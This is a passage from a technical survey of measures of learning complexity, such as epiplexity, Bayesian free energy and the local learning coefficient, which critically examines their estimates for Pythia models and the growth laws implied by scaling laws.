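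More compute can lower complexity, as it did with rule 54, but Finzi and colleagues regard such a drop as unusual. For language, they estimate from scaling laws that epiplexity grows as compute to the power 0.19 while the compute budget is small compared with the dataset, so ten times the compute extracts about 55 percent more structure. In principle, someone with enough compute might replace a language model with a short program that simulates the physical world that produced the text, but no realistic learner could run it.

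The learner's knowledge matters as well as its computing power. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies epiplexity to markets, considers a program that simulates financial crises. A risk model can learn a lot from the simulated price paths, but their epiplexity can collapse if the learner also receives the simulator's code.

The view also changes which data developers should choose. PAC-Bayes bounds are tighter for models with short descriptions. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a developer may still want the most compressible model for a given dataset, but should perhaps choose data that make the model as hard to compress as possible, because it then has more to learn.

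### Programs, networks and budgets

The definition covers all programs, but the measurements used only neural networks, mostly transformers trained in a standard way. This matters a great deal for the automata, because a short program that applies the rule directly would fit easily within the time limit. Computing 48 steps for 64 cells takes about 3,000 lookups in a table of eight entries, while a transformer with only 100,000 parameters uses about 200,000 operations for a single token. By the formal definition, rules 15, 30 and 54 would therefore all have almost no epiplexity or time-bounded entropy.

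Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed architecture and training method introduce errors, but they expect these to be minor in most cases and not to change how datasets rank when their complexities clearly differ. That doesn't hold for the automata if the definition is taken literally. They suggest a better reply in a footnote, which is to replace the set of all programs with the models that a given architecture and training procedure can reach. This makes the automaton results meaningful, but complexity then depends on the kind of learner as well as its computing power. The problem is less pressing for text, since nobody knows of a short, fast program that predicts it well.

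Epiplexity also depends on a compute budget that someone has to choose, and the choice can affect comparisons. Chess games with the final board position written before the moves have higher epiplexity than the same games with the moves first, but the difference disappears at small budgets. Finzi and colleagues consider this dependence essential, because an encrypted message is random to someone who can't break the code, and a measure that ignored this would be wrong for that person. This argument works for a developer comparing two datasets, since developers have definite budgets. It helps less with comparing published figures, which mean little without the budget and the size of the dataset.

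*A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) describes epiplexity as a static quantity that measures how much structure is available, however learning takes place, and offers its own theory as a complement. This description fits the formal definition, which limits how long the best program may run but not how long the search for that program may take. The criticism applies less to the estimates because they include the compute used in a training run, although not the compute used in the many other runs needed to find the best settings.

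Epiplexity is a property of the dataset, which is its main drawback for someone who wants to know how complex a particular model is. One developer might train a small network and another a large one on the same corpus with the same compute budget. The corpus has one epiplexity at that budget, which is the length of the best program for it, and at least one of the two networks is not that program. Finzi and colleagues intend this, since they present epiplexity as a criterion for selecting data, whereas MDL is a criterion for selecting models. One would still need each network's own code length to measure its complexity.

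Even for selecting data, the existing estimates are awkward to use while a model is training. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither prequential nor requential coding provides a signal for each batch that takes little compute and that training could optimize directly. Su and colleagues worked around this by using the current loss in place of the final loss, which is unknown until training ends. They leave open whether maximizing this substitute also maximizes epiplexity.

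## The Bayesian view that complexity is a volume in parameter space

Bayesians measure a trained network's complexity by how precisely its parameters must be set for its predictions to stay nearly as good. If a large region of parameter space predicts nearly as well, a rough setting is enough and the network is simple, whereas if only a tiny region does, the network is complex. The measure is the negative logarithm of that region's share of the space. This is also a code length, but it is calculated from a volume rather than from a message that someone could send.

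### What the evidence charges for

Let φ(w) be the prior over parameter settings w, and L_n(w) the average loss in nats on n examples. The evidence and its negative logarithm, which is called the free energy, are

$$Z_n = \int e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw, \qquad F_n = -\log Z_n$$

Suppose a millionth of the prior volume has a loss of L per example and the rest fits so badly that it adds nothing to the integral. Then Z_n is 10⁻⁶·e^(−nL), and the free energy is nL + 13.8 nats. The 13.8 nats reflect the small fraction of the prior volume that fits the data, and they don't grow with n. This constant is usually larger for a model class that spreads its prior over more functions. If that class's best settings have a lower loss, it still has the lower free energy with enough data, because the difference in loss is multiplied by n.

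The free energy is also the length of a prequential code. A Bayesian learner predicts each example by averaging over all parameter settings, weighted by how well they predicted the earlier examples. The product of the probabilities it assigns to the examples is exactly Z_n.

The penalty for complexity depends on the prior. Wilson discusses a textbook example in which the evidence favors polynomials of intermediate order. The textbook's prior treats all coefficients alike, and a high-order polynomial drawn from it is unlikely to produce the data. With a prior that shrinks the coefficients of higher-order terms more strongly, the evidence could favor a polynomial of arbitrarily high order.

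### The mass of nearly correct models

Feder, Urbanke and Fogel (2025), in *The Universality Lens*, turn this charge into a bound on loss. Their learner predicts with the average of all models in a class, weighted by a nearly uniform prior. They assume that the true source of the data is one of these models. Let W(ε) be the prior mass of the models whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the source is at most ε per token. The learner's expected loss per token, averaged over n tokens, exceeds that of someone who knows the source by at most

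$$\varepsilon + \frac{1}{n}\log\frac{1}{W(\varepsilon)}$$

for any choice of ε. To see why, drop every model outside the ε-region from the average. This can only lower the probability that the learner gives to the data. What remains is W(ε) times the average of the nearby models. The factor W(ε) costs log 1/W(ε) nats in total, and the average of models within ε of the source is itself within ε of it.

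Even if only one part in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of the prior lies within 0.001 bits per token of the source, the excess over a million tokens is at most 0.002 bits per token. This bound holds however many other models the class contains and however badly they would overfit. For Feder and colleagues, a simple model is therefore one with a large prior mass of nearly equivalent models around it, and it needs little data.

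In a linear model, all solutions have about the same mass. In a deep network, many parameter settings give the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. Feder and colleagues illustrate this with a stack of linear layers, which can represent only what a single layer can. Multiplying many random matrices gives a matrix with a few large eigenvalues and many tiny ones. A uniform prior on the stack's parameters therefore favors simple matrices, unlike a uniform prior on a single layer.

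The bound applies to the average over models, but a developer normally trains one network. Feder and colleagues suggest approximating the average by training several networks with added noise, and they think a single network may often come close to it.

### The regular case

W(ε) depends on how quickly the mass of good models shrinks as the tolerance ε decreases. Classical statistics gives this rate for regular models, in which different parameters always give different predictions and the loss curves upwards in every direction around the best setting w*.

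If two settings differ in average loss by less than 1/n, they differ by less than one nat on the whole dataset, which is too little to prefer one over the other. Near w* the loss rises with the square of the distance, so each parameter has to be within roughly 1/√n of its best value. With d parameters, the acceptable share of the volume is proportional to n^(−d/2), and

$$F_n \approx nL_n(w^*) + \frac{d}{2}\log n$$

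Twice this quantity is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which statisticians use to choose between models. *Information criteria as statistical complexity measures for AI models* (Rahmouni, 2026) points out that BIC approximates the evidence only for large samples and under regularity conditions.

For a network with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the formula gives about 12 nats, or 17 bits, per parameter. The requential code for compute-optimal models used about 1 bit per parameter. The formula's figure is large partly because it treats every parameter as if the data determined it precisely.

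A better count gives each direction partial credit. Let μ_i be the curvature of the average loss in direction i, and let α be the strength of a Gaussian prior. The effective number of parameters is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{n\mu_i}{n\mu_i+\alpha}$$

Wilson writes each term as λ/(λ + α), where λ is an eigenvalue of the total curvature. A direction counts almost fully if the data constrain it much more than the prior does, and hardly at all if the prior dominates. Here are the contributions of five directions, with α set to 1.

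| Examples (n) | μ = 1 | μ = 0.1 | μ = 0.01 | μ = 0.001 | μ = 0.0001 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 3.5 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 4.9 |
| 10,000,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |

The model and its curvatures are the same in every row, but the count rises from 1.5 towards d = 5, so it depends on the amount of data as much as on the model. Only directions with exactly zero curvature are never counted. The effective dimension of Abbas and colleagues behaves similarly. As n grows, it tends to the largest rank of the Fisher information matrix (the number of directions that affect the predictions at all).

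The count of effective parameters is still useful when n is fixed. Wilson cites a 2020 finding that larger networks had fewer effective parameters after training than smaller ones. The count also depends on how the model is parameterized. Measuring a parameter in different units changes its curvature, which changes the count unless the prior changes to match.

### Why networks are not regular

Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. If the correct output equals the input, every pair on the curve w₁w₂ = 1 works equally well, including w₁ = w₂ = 1 and w₁ = 2, w₂ = ½. If the correct output is always 0, either parameter can be 0 and the other can be anything. The best settings then form a cross, and at its center the loss has no curvature in any direction. Larger networks have the same kind of redundancy, since a hidden unit's input weights have no effect when its output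 weights are zero.

A model with such redundancies is singular, and the argument that gave (d/2) log n fails for it because the good settings don't form an ellipsoid around a single point. Sumio Watanabe, who developed singular learning theory, found what replaces it. In the notation of *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026), except for the letter m,

$$F_n = nL_n(w_0) + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O_p(1)$$

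Here w₀ is the true parameter, λ is the learning coefficient and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. The last term is bounded in probability as n grows. In a regular model λ is d/2 and m is 1. In a singular model λ is smaller, and it depends on both the source of the data and the architecture.

Both numbers describe how volume shrinks. Let V(ε) be the volume of settings whose population loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε goes to zero,

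$$V(\varepsilon) \sim c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log\varepsilon)^{m-1}$$

The free energy follows from this, at least roughly, when ε is 1/n. The parameter settings that n examples cannot distinguish from the best one have a volume of about c·n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1), and the negative logarithm of this volume gives the terms in λ and m.

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is the same exponent, measured around one solution. In the following examples, K is the excess loss and both parameters range from −1 to 1.

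| Excess loss K | λ | Share of the square with K ≤ 10⁻² | K ≤ 10⁻⁴ | K ≤ 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 0.79% | 0.0079% | 0.00000079% |
| w₁² | 1/2 | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 1/4 | 53% | 19% | 2.0% |

For w₁² + w₂², the good settings form a disc with area πε, so λ is 1, as the regular theory predicts for two parameters. For w₁², the second parameter has no effect, and the good settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε. For w₁²w₂⁴, they form a cross with flared arms that fills exactly 2ε^(1/4) − ε^(1/2) of the square. Every curvature is zero at the center of the cross, so the effective number of parameters there would be 0, although specifying a good setting still takes some information.

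The LLC, λ, is the number of extra bits needed to specify a good enough setting when we halve an already small tolerance. This is one bit for the disc, half a bit for the strip and a quarter of a bit for w₁²w₂⁴.

The multiplicity m matters for the network that multiplies its input by w₁ and w₂ when the right answer is 0. Its excess loss is proportional to w₁²w₂². The share of the square where w₁²w₂² ≤ ε is √ε·(1 + ½ log 1/ε), so λ is ½, as for the strip, but m is 2. At ε = 10⁻⁴ the share is 5.6 percent, compared with 1 percent for the strip.

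Watanabe's formula also agrees with the bound of Feder and colleagues. If W(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, their bound is tightest at ε = λ/n, and the learner's total excess loss over n tokens is at most about λ log n.

### A definition that needs no dataset

The formula for the effective number of parameters includes the sample size n, and evidence and prequential codes depend on particular data. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines the LLC on the population loss, with no sample size in the definition. Doubling the number of tokens from the same source therefore leaves the LLC of a given solution unchanged. This makes the LLC a natural candidate for one-pass training, where there may be no fixed dataset.

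More data can still change which solution a Bayesian learner prefers. The learner favors solutions with a lower nL + λ log n, and as n grows, a lower loss L eventually outweighs a larger coefficient λ. But each solution's λ doesn't change as data is added. Lau and colleagues also prove that λ stays the same under smooth, invertible changes of variables, such as measuring the parameters in different units.

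The definition describes only the limit in which ε goes to zero. It therefore ignores the constant c, which may not be small for a large network. In the example with five curvatures, the true exponent is 2.5, but after ten training examples most of the five directions hardly matter yet. The terms that Watanabe's formula leaves out are bounded as n grows, but with billions of parameters they could exceed λ log n at any realistic n. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates the local volume itself instead of the rate at which it shrinks.

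The LLC also requires a local minimum of the loss, and a language model whose training stops while the loss is still falling isn't at one. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* avoids this problem by measuring how far the model's predictions diverge from the original's when its parameters are changed. This divergence is zero at the trained parameters and never negative, so any network is at a minimum of it.

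### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can measure the volume directly in a space with a billion dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead move the parameters at random around the solution w* and record how much the loss rises. They draw settings from the distribution

$$p(w) \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big(-n\beta\,L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\Big)$$

and compute

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\text{average of } L_n(w) - L_n(w^*)\big)$$

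If the volume of parameter settings with excess loss up to K grows as K^λ, and a setting with excess loss K has weight exp(−nβK), then the average excess loss is exactly λ/(nβ). Multiplying this average by nβ gives λ.

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) draws the settings. Each step moves the parameters down the gradient of the loss on a small batch, pulls them back towards w* with strength γ, and adds random noise. The theory sets β to 1/log n.

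nβ and γ determine the scale of the measurement. A larger nβ restricts the samples to settings with a smaller excess loss. The pull γ keeps the samples near w*, and without the loss term each parameter would vary by about 1/√γ. According to *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), γ has to be weak enough for the samples to cover the basin around w* and strong enough to keep them out of neighboring basins.

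For a quadratic loss the effect of both settings has an exact formula. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, point out that the estimate is then half the effective number of parameters,

$$\hat\lambda = \frac12\sum_i \frac{\mu_i}{\mu_i + \gamma/(n\beta)}$$

Directions with a curvature well below γ/(nβ) add very little to the estimate. For the five curvatures in the earlier table, the estimate is 0.76 when nβ/γ is 10 and 1.7 when it is 1,000, while the true value is 2.5. The estimate therefore depends on sample size through the estimator's settings, even though the definition removed that dependence.

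Lau and colleagues found the estimates accurate for deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, for which theorists know the true coefficients. They also found that training an image network with higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum led to lower estimates and better test accuracy, even though most runs had a training loss near zero. Those runs made many passes over the training data, and there was a generalization gap to explain.

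### Compressing the Pythia models

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect the coefficient to description length. They prove that there is a two-part code whose length exceeds that of the ideal code by λ log n − (m−1) log log n, plus a term that stays bounded in probability. In this code, the sender and receiver agree on a finite list of distributions, chosen so that every distribution the model can represent is within about 1/n of one on the list. A distribution that takes up a large volume of parameter space gets a short name. A spacing of about 1/n is the best compromise between the lengths of the two parts.

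They then compared LLC estimates with actual compression, using Pythia models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters at checkpoints from 2,000 to 90,000 training steps. They rounded every parameter to evenly spaced levels and looked for the smallest number of levels that raised the loss by no more than 0.5 nats per token. Within each model, checkpoints with a higher estimated LLC needed more levels. After they excluded some checkpoints, straight lines fitted this relation with an R² of about 0.98 or higher.

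Urdshals and colleagues say that their theory predicts this linear relation, but the equation they cite is about bits. For a loss tolerance ε, it gives the number of bits per parameter as

$$b \approx \frac{\lambda}{d}\,\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

A parameter with b bits can take 2^b levels, so if the number of bits is linear in λ, the number of levels is exponential in λ. The plots show the number of levels. Over a narrow range, an exponential curve is nearly straight. If it doubles from one end to the other, a straight line fits it with an R² of about 0.99. High R² values are therefore compatible with the equation, but they can't show that it describes the data better than a linear relation between λ and the number of levels.

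The sizes are very different. With a tolerance of 0.5 nats, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so the equation gives λ bits for the whole model. The LLC estimates of λ were in the hundreds, while rounding each parameter to just three possible values would take 1.6 bits per parameter. The equation ignores the constant c and is meant for small ε, and 0.5 nats isn't small.

The derivation also has a gap, because the equation requires only that a cell of the rounding grid have no more volume than the region of good settings, and such a cell may still not fit inside that region. In the example with excess loss w₁², rounding has to place w₁ within √ε of its best value. With the same grid for both parameters, this takes about ½ log₂(1/ε) bits for each, as in the disc example, but the equation gives only half the total. Uniform rounding can't achieve that saving, though a code that left out the useless parameter could.

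The remaining evidence is a correlation between two measurements made in different ways. Urdshals and colleagues value it as an independent check on the LLC estimates, and it does give them some support. Other kinds of compression agreed less well with the estimates. Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones mostly gave the expected relation, but the relation flattened late in training for the largest model. Pruning gave curves too irregular to use. Training time is a possible confounder, because both the LLC estimate and the number of levels rose steadily during training in most of the models. The paper's plots of levels against training steps look much like those against the LLC, so almost any quantity that rises during training would have correlated with compressibility.

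### What the estimates measure in large models

Urdshals and colleagues set nβ to 30. The estimate is nβ times the average rise in loss, so a value of 100 means that the sampled models were on average 3.3 nats per token worse than the trained one. That is far more than the 0.5 nats they allowed in compression, and it is hard to regard such samples as performing about as well as the trained model.

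Ji and colleagues examined this problem in Pythia-1B on the task of closing nested brackets. They defined a region in which the model's predictions diverge from the original by at most 0.02 nats. With γ at 100, a standard setting, none of their 48 sampling runs ended inside this region, and the parameters typically moved by three or more times their usual size. Most of the estimated coefficients were negative, which is impossible for a true coefficient. This happened because the sampler had in effect fine-tuned the model on the brackets and lowered its loss. Keeping the samples inside the region would have required a γ of about 700,000, at which the loss has almost no influence on where the samples go. Urdshals and colleagues used a γ of 300 with a different version of the sampler.

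With much looser settings, Ji and colleagues found that the estimate for the whole model mostly tracked the negative of its loss, with a correlation of 0.99 over all 154 checkpoints. The sampled models were nearly as bad as random guessing at every checkpoint, so the rise in loss from the trained model to the sampled ones was largest where the trained model was best. This explanation works much less well after step 2,000, where the checkpoints of Urdshals and colleagues begin.

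Ji and colleagues then measured each attention head and feed-forward layer separately and kept the samples inside the region. The loss there was almost perfectly quadratic. At one typical setting, terms above second order changed the estimate by about 0.03 percent, so the LLC estimate was almost exactly half the effective number of parameters. More complicated shapes, such as the flared cross of w₁²w₂⁴, made no visible difference at that scale.

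The count also kept growing, by about fourfold for each tenfold increase in nβ/γ between 10⁴ and 10⁶. The curvatures ran continuously from large to tiny, with no gap separating the directions the model uses from those it doesn't. The count has to level off eventually, because each component has a finite number of parameters, but the study did not reach that point. For these components, the fixed value that makes the LLC attractive for unbounded data exists in theory, but nobody has measured it. The evidence comes from one model and one artificial task.

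No one can check the estimates for transformers against true values. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an exact algorithm for two-parameter models and suggests using its results to calibrate the samplers. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds for three-layer networks at singular points, where an earlier formula doesn't directly apply. The theory of the samplers is also incomplete. *From Global to Local* (2025) shows that the usual guarantees for SGLD rest on assumptions that fail for a linear network with more than one layer.

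Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They could not get stable estimates with the theoretical value of β, and they found that the estimates depend on the value they use instead. They therefore compare only checkpoints of the same model, using the same settings. These comparisons may be sound even if the estimates are far from the true coefficients, but they can't show whether one model is simpler than another that is built differently.

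### From Bayesian learners to trained networks

The theorems about code length and excess loss assume that the model can represent the true source distribution. Almost certainly, no transformer can represent the distribution of web text exactly. Feder and colleagues sketch an extension that replaces the true source with the best available model, so that complexity becomes the mass of models close to the best one, but they leave the details to later work.

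The code-length theorem of Urdshals and colleagues also assumes that the examples are independent. They call this a severe weakness for language and propose treating each full context window, 2,048 tokens in Pythia, as one example. This is reasonable for pretraining if the windows arrive in random order, but it does not cover fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that singular learning theory is exact for Bayesian learners but doesn't apply directly to stochastic gradient descent. A Bayesian learner prefers solutions with a low λ because they occupy more volume, whereas gradient descent follows a single path and might never come near them. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) partly connects the theory to gradient-based training. It proves that, at small learning rates, the noise in SGLD pulls the parameters towards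 more singular regions, and that the pull becomes extremely strong near those regions. The proof requires an analytic loss, meaning one that equals its power series near every point. Networks whose activation functions have a sharp corner, such as ReLU, would need a separate theory.

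## Whether complexity settles or keeps growing as data grow

By definition, the local learning coefficient of a solution stays the same however much data a model has seen. Code lengths and epiplexity are totals that may level off or keep rising as data accumulate, depending on whether the learner runs out of things to learn. A good learner soon does if a simple rule produces the data, but not if the data contain ever rarer facts and ever finer patterns.

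### Three growth laws

In *Predictability, complexity and learning*, Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001) simulated three chains of a billion magnetic spins. Each spin points up or down, so a chain is a long string of ones and zeros. In the first chain, each spin influenced only its neighbors, with a strength that never changed. In the second, the strength changed at random every 400,000 spins. In the third, distant spins also influenced one another, through many separate strengths that also changed every 400,000 spins.

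The entropy of a stretch of n spins grew almost in proportion to n in all three chains. After Bialek and colleagues subtracted the proportional part, the remainder was constant in the chain with a fixed strength, grew as the logarithm of n in the chain with one changing strength, and grew as a power of n in the long-range chain. An observer of the fixed chain needs only the last spin to predict the next one. In the chain with one changing strength, a longer stretch gives a better estimate of that one strength, and in the long-range chain it also reveals weaker influences over longer distances.

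In symbols, the entropy of n observations is S(n) = S₀n + S₁(n), where S₁ grows more slowly than n. The predictive information is the mutual information between the n observations so far and all the observations to come,

$$I_{\text{pred}}(n) = \lim_{m\to\infty}\big[S(n)+S(m)-S(n+m)\big] = S_1(n)$$

The terms in S₀ cancel, so pure randomness adds nothing to predictive information. The code length for the next observation exceeds its length under perfect knowledge by S₁(n+1) − S₁(n). Predictive information is therefore the area between an ideal learner's loss curve and the lowest possible loss. As the data grow, its share of everything the learner has observed shrinks toward zero.

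| Growth law | Information after n observations | Excess loss on the next one | Effect of ten times more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | At most a constant | Falls fast enough for the sum to stay finite | Eventually adds almost nothing |
| Logarithmic, K parameters | (K/2) ln n | K/(2n) | Adds about 1.15K nats |
| Power law | Proportional to n^(1−β) | Proportional to n^(−β) | Multiplies it by 10^(1−β) |

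Growth is bounded if a finite program describes the source. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory, considered a learner that averages the predictions of all programs, giving a program of L bits a weight of about 2^−L. If the source has a program of K bits, this average gives any data at least 2^−K times the probability the source gives them. The learner's total loss therefore exceeds that of a predictor that knows the source by at most K bits, however long the data. For a program of 10,000 bits, the excess averages at most 0.01 bits per observation over a million observations.

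No computer can run Solomonoff's learner, but an ordinary network can behave similarly on a simple source. In the epiplexity experiment with eight-symbol sequences and a partly hidden table of probabilities, a three-layer transformer came close to the theoretical minimum loss, and larger models did hardly any better. Finzi and colleagues expect the epiplexity of such data to stabilize as data and compute grow.

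Complexity grows logarithmically with the amount of data if the source has a fixed number of unknown parameters that can take any value. Bialek and colleagues' main example is fitting K coefficients to n noisy points. The uncertainty about each coefficient shrinks as 1/√n, so stating each one takes about ½ log₂ n bits, and doubling the data adds half a bit per parameter. The λ log n term in singular learning theory also grows logarithmically, but with a smaller coefficient.

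Bialek and colleagues obtained a power law for a learner who has to estimate a smooth probability curve without a formula for it. With n samples, the learner can distinguish about √n separate segments of the curve, and the predictive information also grows as √n. Bialek and colleagues warn against multiplying √n segments by ½ log₂ n bits each, because the newest segments have had few samples to determine them. Adding up the gain from each sample gives √n growth without the logarithm.

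The three laws follow from Feder and colleagues' bound on a Bayesian learner's loss. Over n tokens, the total excess is at most nε + log 1/W(ε) for any ε, where W(ε) is the prior mass of models within ε of the truth. In Solomonoff's case, W never falls below 2^−K, so the bound is constant. If W shrinks as ε^λ, as in singular learning theory, the result is the logarithmic law. If good models are so rare that W is about exp(−b/ε^μ), the ε that minimizes the bound is proportional to n^(−1/(μ+1)), and the total grows as n^(μ/(μ+1)). Bialek and colleagues derive the same exponent, and the smooth curve is the case μ = 1.

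They also found a hint that language follows a power law. In 1951, Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next letter of a text from the letters before it. When Wolfgang Hilberg reanalyzed the results in 1990, S₁ seemed to grow as the square root of n, the number of letters. But n in that experiment is the length of the passage a reader sees, not the size of a training corpus.

Bialek and colleagues argue that only the part of S₁ that keeps growing should count as complexity, because the constant part changes when someone re-encodes the data locally, for instance by correcting spelling errors from the neighboring letters. By this standard, every source whose S₁ stays bounded has zero complexity, even one whose shortest program takes a billion bits. That may suit a theory of data streams, but it is an odd way to measure how much a model has learned.

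### The power law implied by scaling laws

The usual scaling law for language models gives the loss of a model with N parameters after D tokens as E + A/N^α + B/D^β. Suppose it also describes the loss during a single run. The area above the final loss, which the description-length view uses as a rough estimate of the information in a model, is then

$$\int_0^D \left(\frac{B}{u^\beta}-\frac{B}{D^\beta}\right)du \;=\; \frac{B\,D^{1-\beta}}{1-\beta} - B\,D^{1-\beta} \;=\; \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,B\,D^{1-\beta}$$

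E and A/N^α cancel because they are constant throughout the run. Finzi and colleagues give this derivation in their work on compute-optimal models, but their printed result omits the factor B. The omission doesn't affect the exponent, but it changes the result by a factor of about 2,000.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the best-known law of this kind and found β to be about 0.366 and B about 2,085. With these constants, the formula gives the following estimates.

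| Training tokens | Information (billions of bits) | Bits per token | Bits per parameter, 7-billion-parameter model | Bits per parameter, model with 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹¹ | 16 | 0.16 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 10¹² | 71 | 0.071 | 10 | 1.4 |
| 10¹³ | 305 | 0.030 | 44 | 0.61 |

Going from one trillion tokens to ten trillion multiplies the total by 4.3, while the information per token falls by more than half. (The law overstates the loss in the first few million tokens, since at a single token it gives more than 2,000 nats. Capping it at a realistic level would lower the total by only about 15 million nats.)

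Generalization guarantees can still improve when complexity grows this way. A PAC-Bayes bound depends on the complexity per token, which falls as D^−β if the total grows as D^(1−β). Finzi and colleagues calculate that the bound on the generalization gap would eventually fall as D^(−β/2), because the term for smoothing the predictions shrinks most slowly. They suspect that a better way of limiting the loss would give the faster rate D^−β. The gap would then shrink at the same rate as the data term in the scaling law and could be an unnoticed part of it.

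### More bits than the model can hold

In experiments on memorizing random data, transformers had a storage capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold about 25 billion bits. The estimate for a trillion tokens is nearly three times as much. For ten trillion tokens it is 44 bits per parameter, more than the 32 bits each parameter takes up in an uncompressed file. The finished weights can't contain that much information, so the estimate must also include something else.

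Part of the problem is that the formula no longer includes model size. For a trillion tokens it gives 71 billion bits, even for a model with a million parameters, whose uncompressed weights take up only 32 million bits. Either the scaling law fails for a model this small trained for this long, or the loss keeps falling because the optimizer is slow and most of the area has little to do with information stored in the weights.

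Slow learning inflates the area in larger models too, which is one reason the area was typically several times the requential code length. Dividing the trillion-token estimate by three would reduce it to about 24 billion bits, just within the capacity of the 7-billion-parameter model. This is only a plausibility check, because the largest models in the requential experiments had about a billion parameters.

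The area, like the requential code, includes information the model has since forgotten, so the total for a long run could exceed the model's capacity even if every bit counted were real.

Another problem with loss curves from actual runs is that developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which makes the loss drop quickly. Because the area is measured from the final loss, a late drop of 0.05 nats adds 0.05 nats for every earlier token. Over a trillion tokens, this adds 72 billion bits, as much as the whole estimate from the scaling law. Little of this is likely to be new information, because averaging the weights over recent steps has a similar effect on the loss. The scaling law avoids this error because it describes finished runs of different lengths.

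### The Pythia measurement

For the Pythia models at about 20 tokens per parameter, Finzi and colleagues fitted the measured area as 6 × 10⁵·N^0.5, with an uncertainty of 0.1 in the exponent. Because tokens grow in proportion to parameters here, the scaling law predicts an exponent of about 0.63, which they consider close. A tenfold increase in size multiplies the information by 3.2 under the fit and by 4.3 under the scaling law.

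The fitted curve and the formula agree less well on the number of bits. For a model with a billion parameters, the curve gives about three times as many. The Pythia models were trained on different text and with different settings, either of which can change the area.

The size of a 4-bit quantized file grows in proportion to N. If the area grows only as the square root of N, it must eventually become smaller than the file, although it was larger for the Pythia models. Finzi and colleagues put the crossover at about 20 billion parameters in their text and about 30 billion in a figure caption. This difference matters little because the exponent is uncertain. If the curve's value at a billion parameters is held fixed, the crossover is near 13 billion for an exponent of 0.4 and near 49 billion for an exponent of 0.6. All of these estimates are extrapolations, because the largest Pythia model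 has 12 billion parameters.

The compute-optimal models of Qiu and colleagues provide better evidence for slower-than-linear growth. Except among the smallest models, requential code length per parameter fell as model size increased, while total code length still grew.

### Epiplexity with unlimited compute

Epiplexity is defined for a whole dataset, so it can grow with compute or with the dataset. Finzi and colleagues separate the two by letting compute go to infinity. Let ℒ(u) be the loss of an arbitrarily large model after u training tokens, and suppose the model should help describe a dataset of 𝒟 tokens as briefly as possible. If training stops after D tokens, the area estimate plus the cost of the dataset is

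$$\int_0^D \mathcal L(u)\,du - D\,\mathcal L(D) + \mathcal D\,\mathcal L(D)$$

The derivative with respect to D is (𝒟 − D)ℒ′(D). Since the loss is falling, ℒ′ is negative, and the total shrinks until D reaches 𝒟 and grows after that. The best learner therefore trains on as many tokens as the dataset contains. With the scaling law, epiplexity tends to

$$S_\infty = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,D_0^{\beta}\,\mathcal D^{1-\beta}$$

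where D₀^β is the constant B. This is the same formula as before, so for a fixed dataset epiplexity levels off as compute grows, but for a growing dataset it has no limit.

The formula also gives the amount of structure the learner misses. For an ideal loss curve of this shape, the predictive information is B𝒟^(1−β)/(1−β), and epiplexity is a fraction β of that. The rest counts as time-bounded entropy, because a model trained on 𝒟 tokens still has an excess loss of B/𝒟^β on each of them. For a trillion tokens, the model learns about 71 billion bits and leaves about 123 billion unlearned. By this calculation, time-bounded entropy contains more learnable structure than epiplexity does, even though it is mostly noise.

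Finzi and colleagues prove a weaker result without assuming a scaling law. With unlimited compute, a larger dataset from the same source never has lower epiplexity. More data increases the benefit of a lower loss, while the description length of any particular model stays the same, so a longer model can only become more worthwhile. The result is compatible with all three growth laws, including the bounded one.

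### Where the extra structure could come from

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, explain the power law by the rarity of facts. They start from the Kolmogorov structure function, which gives the shortest encoding of a dataset X that is possible with a model of limited complexity,

$$h_X(a) = \min_{M}\{-\log P_M(X) : K(P_M)\le a\}$$

With a small complexity allowance a, the best model captures syntax, which helps with every sentence. A larger allowance lets it add common facts and then rarer ones. Past a certain point only noise is left, and a more complex model just memorizes that noise. The simplest model that leaves only noise unexplained is called the minimal sufficient statistic. Pan and colleagues assume that this model grows with the corpus, because new text mentions new species, people and events.

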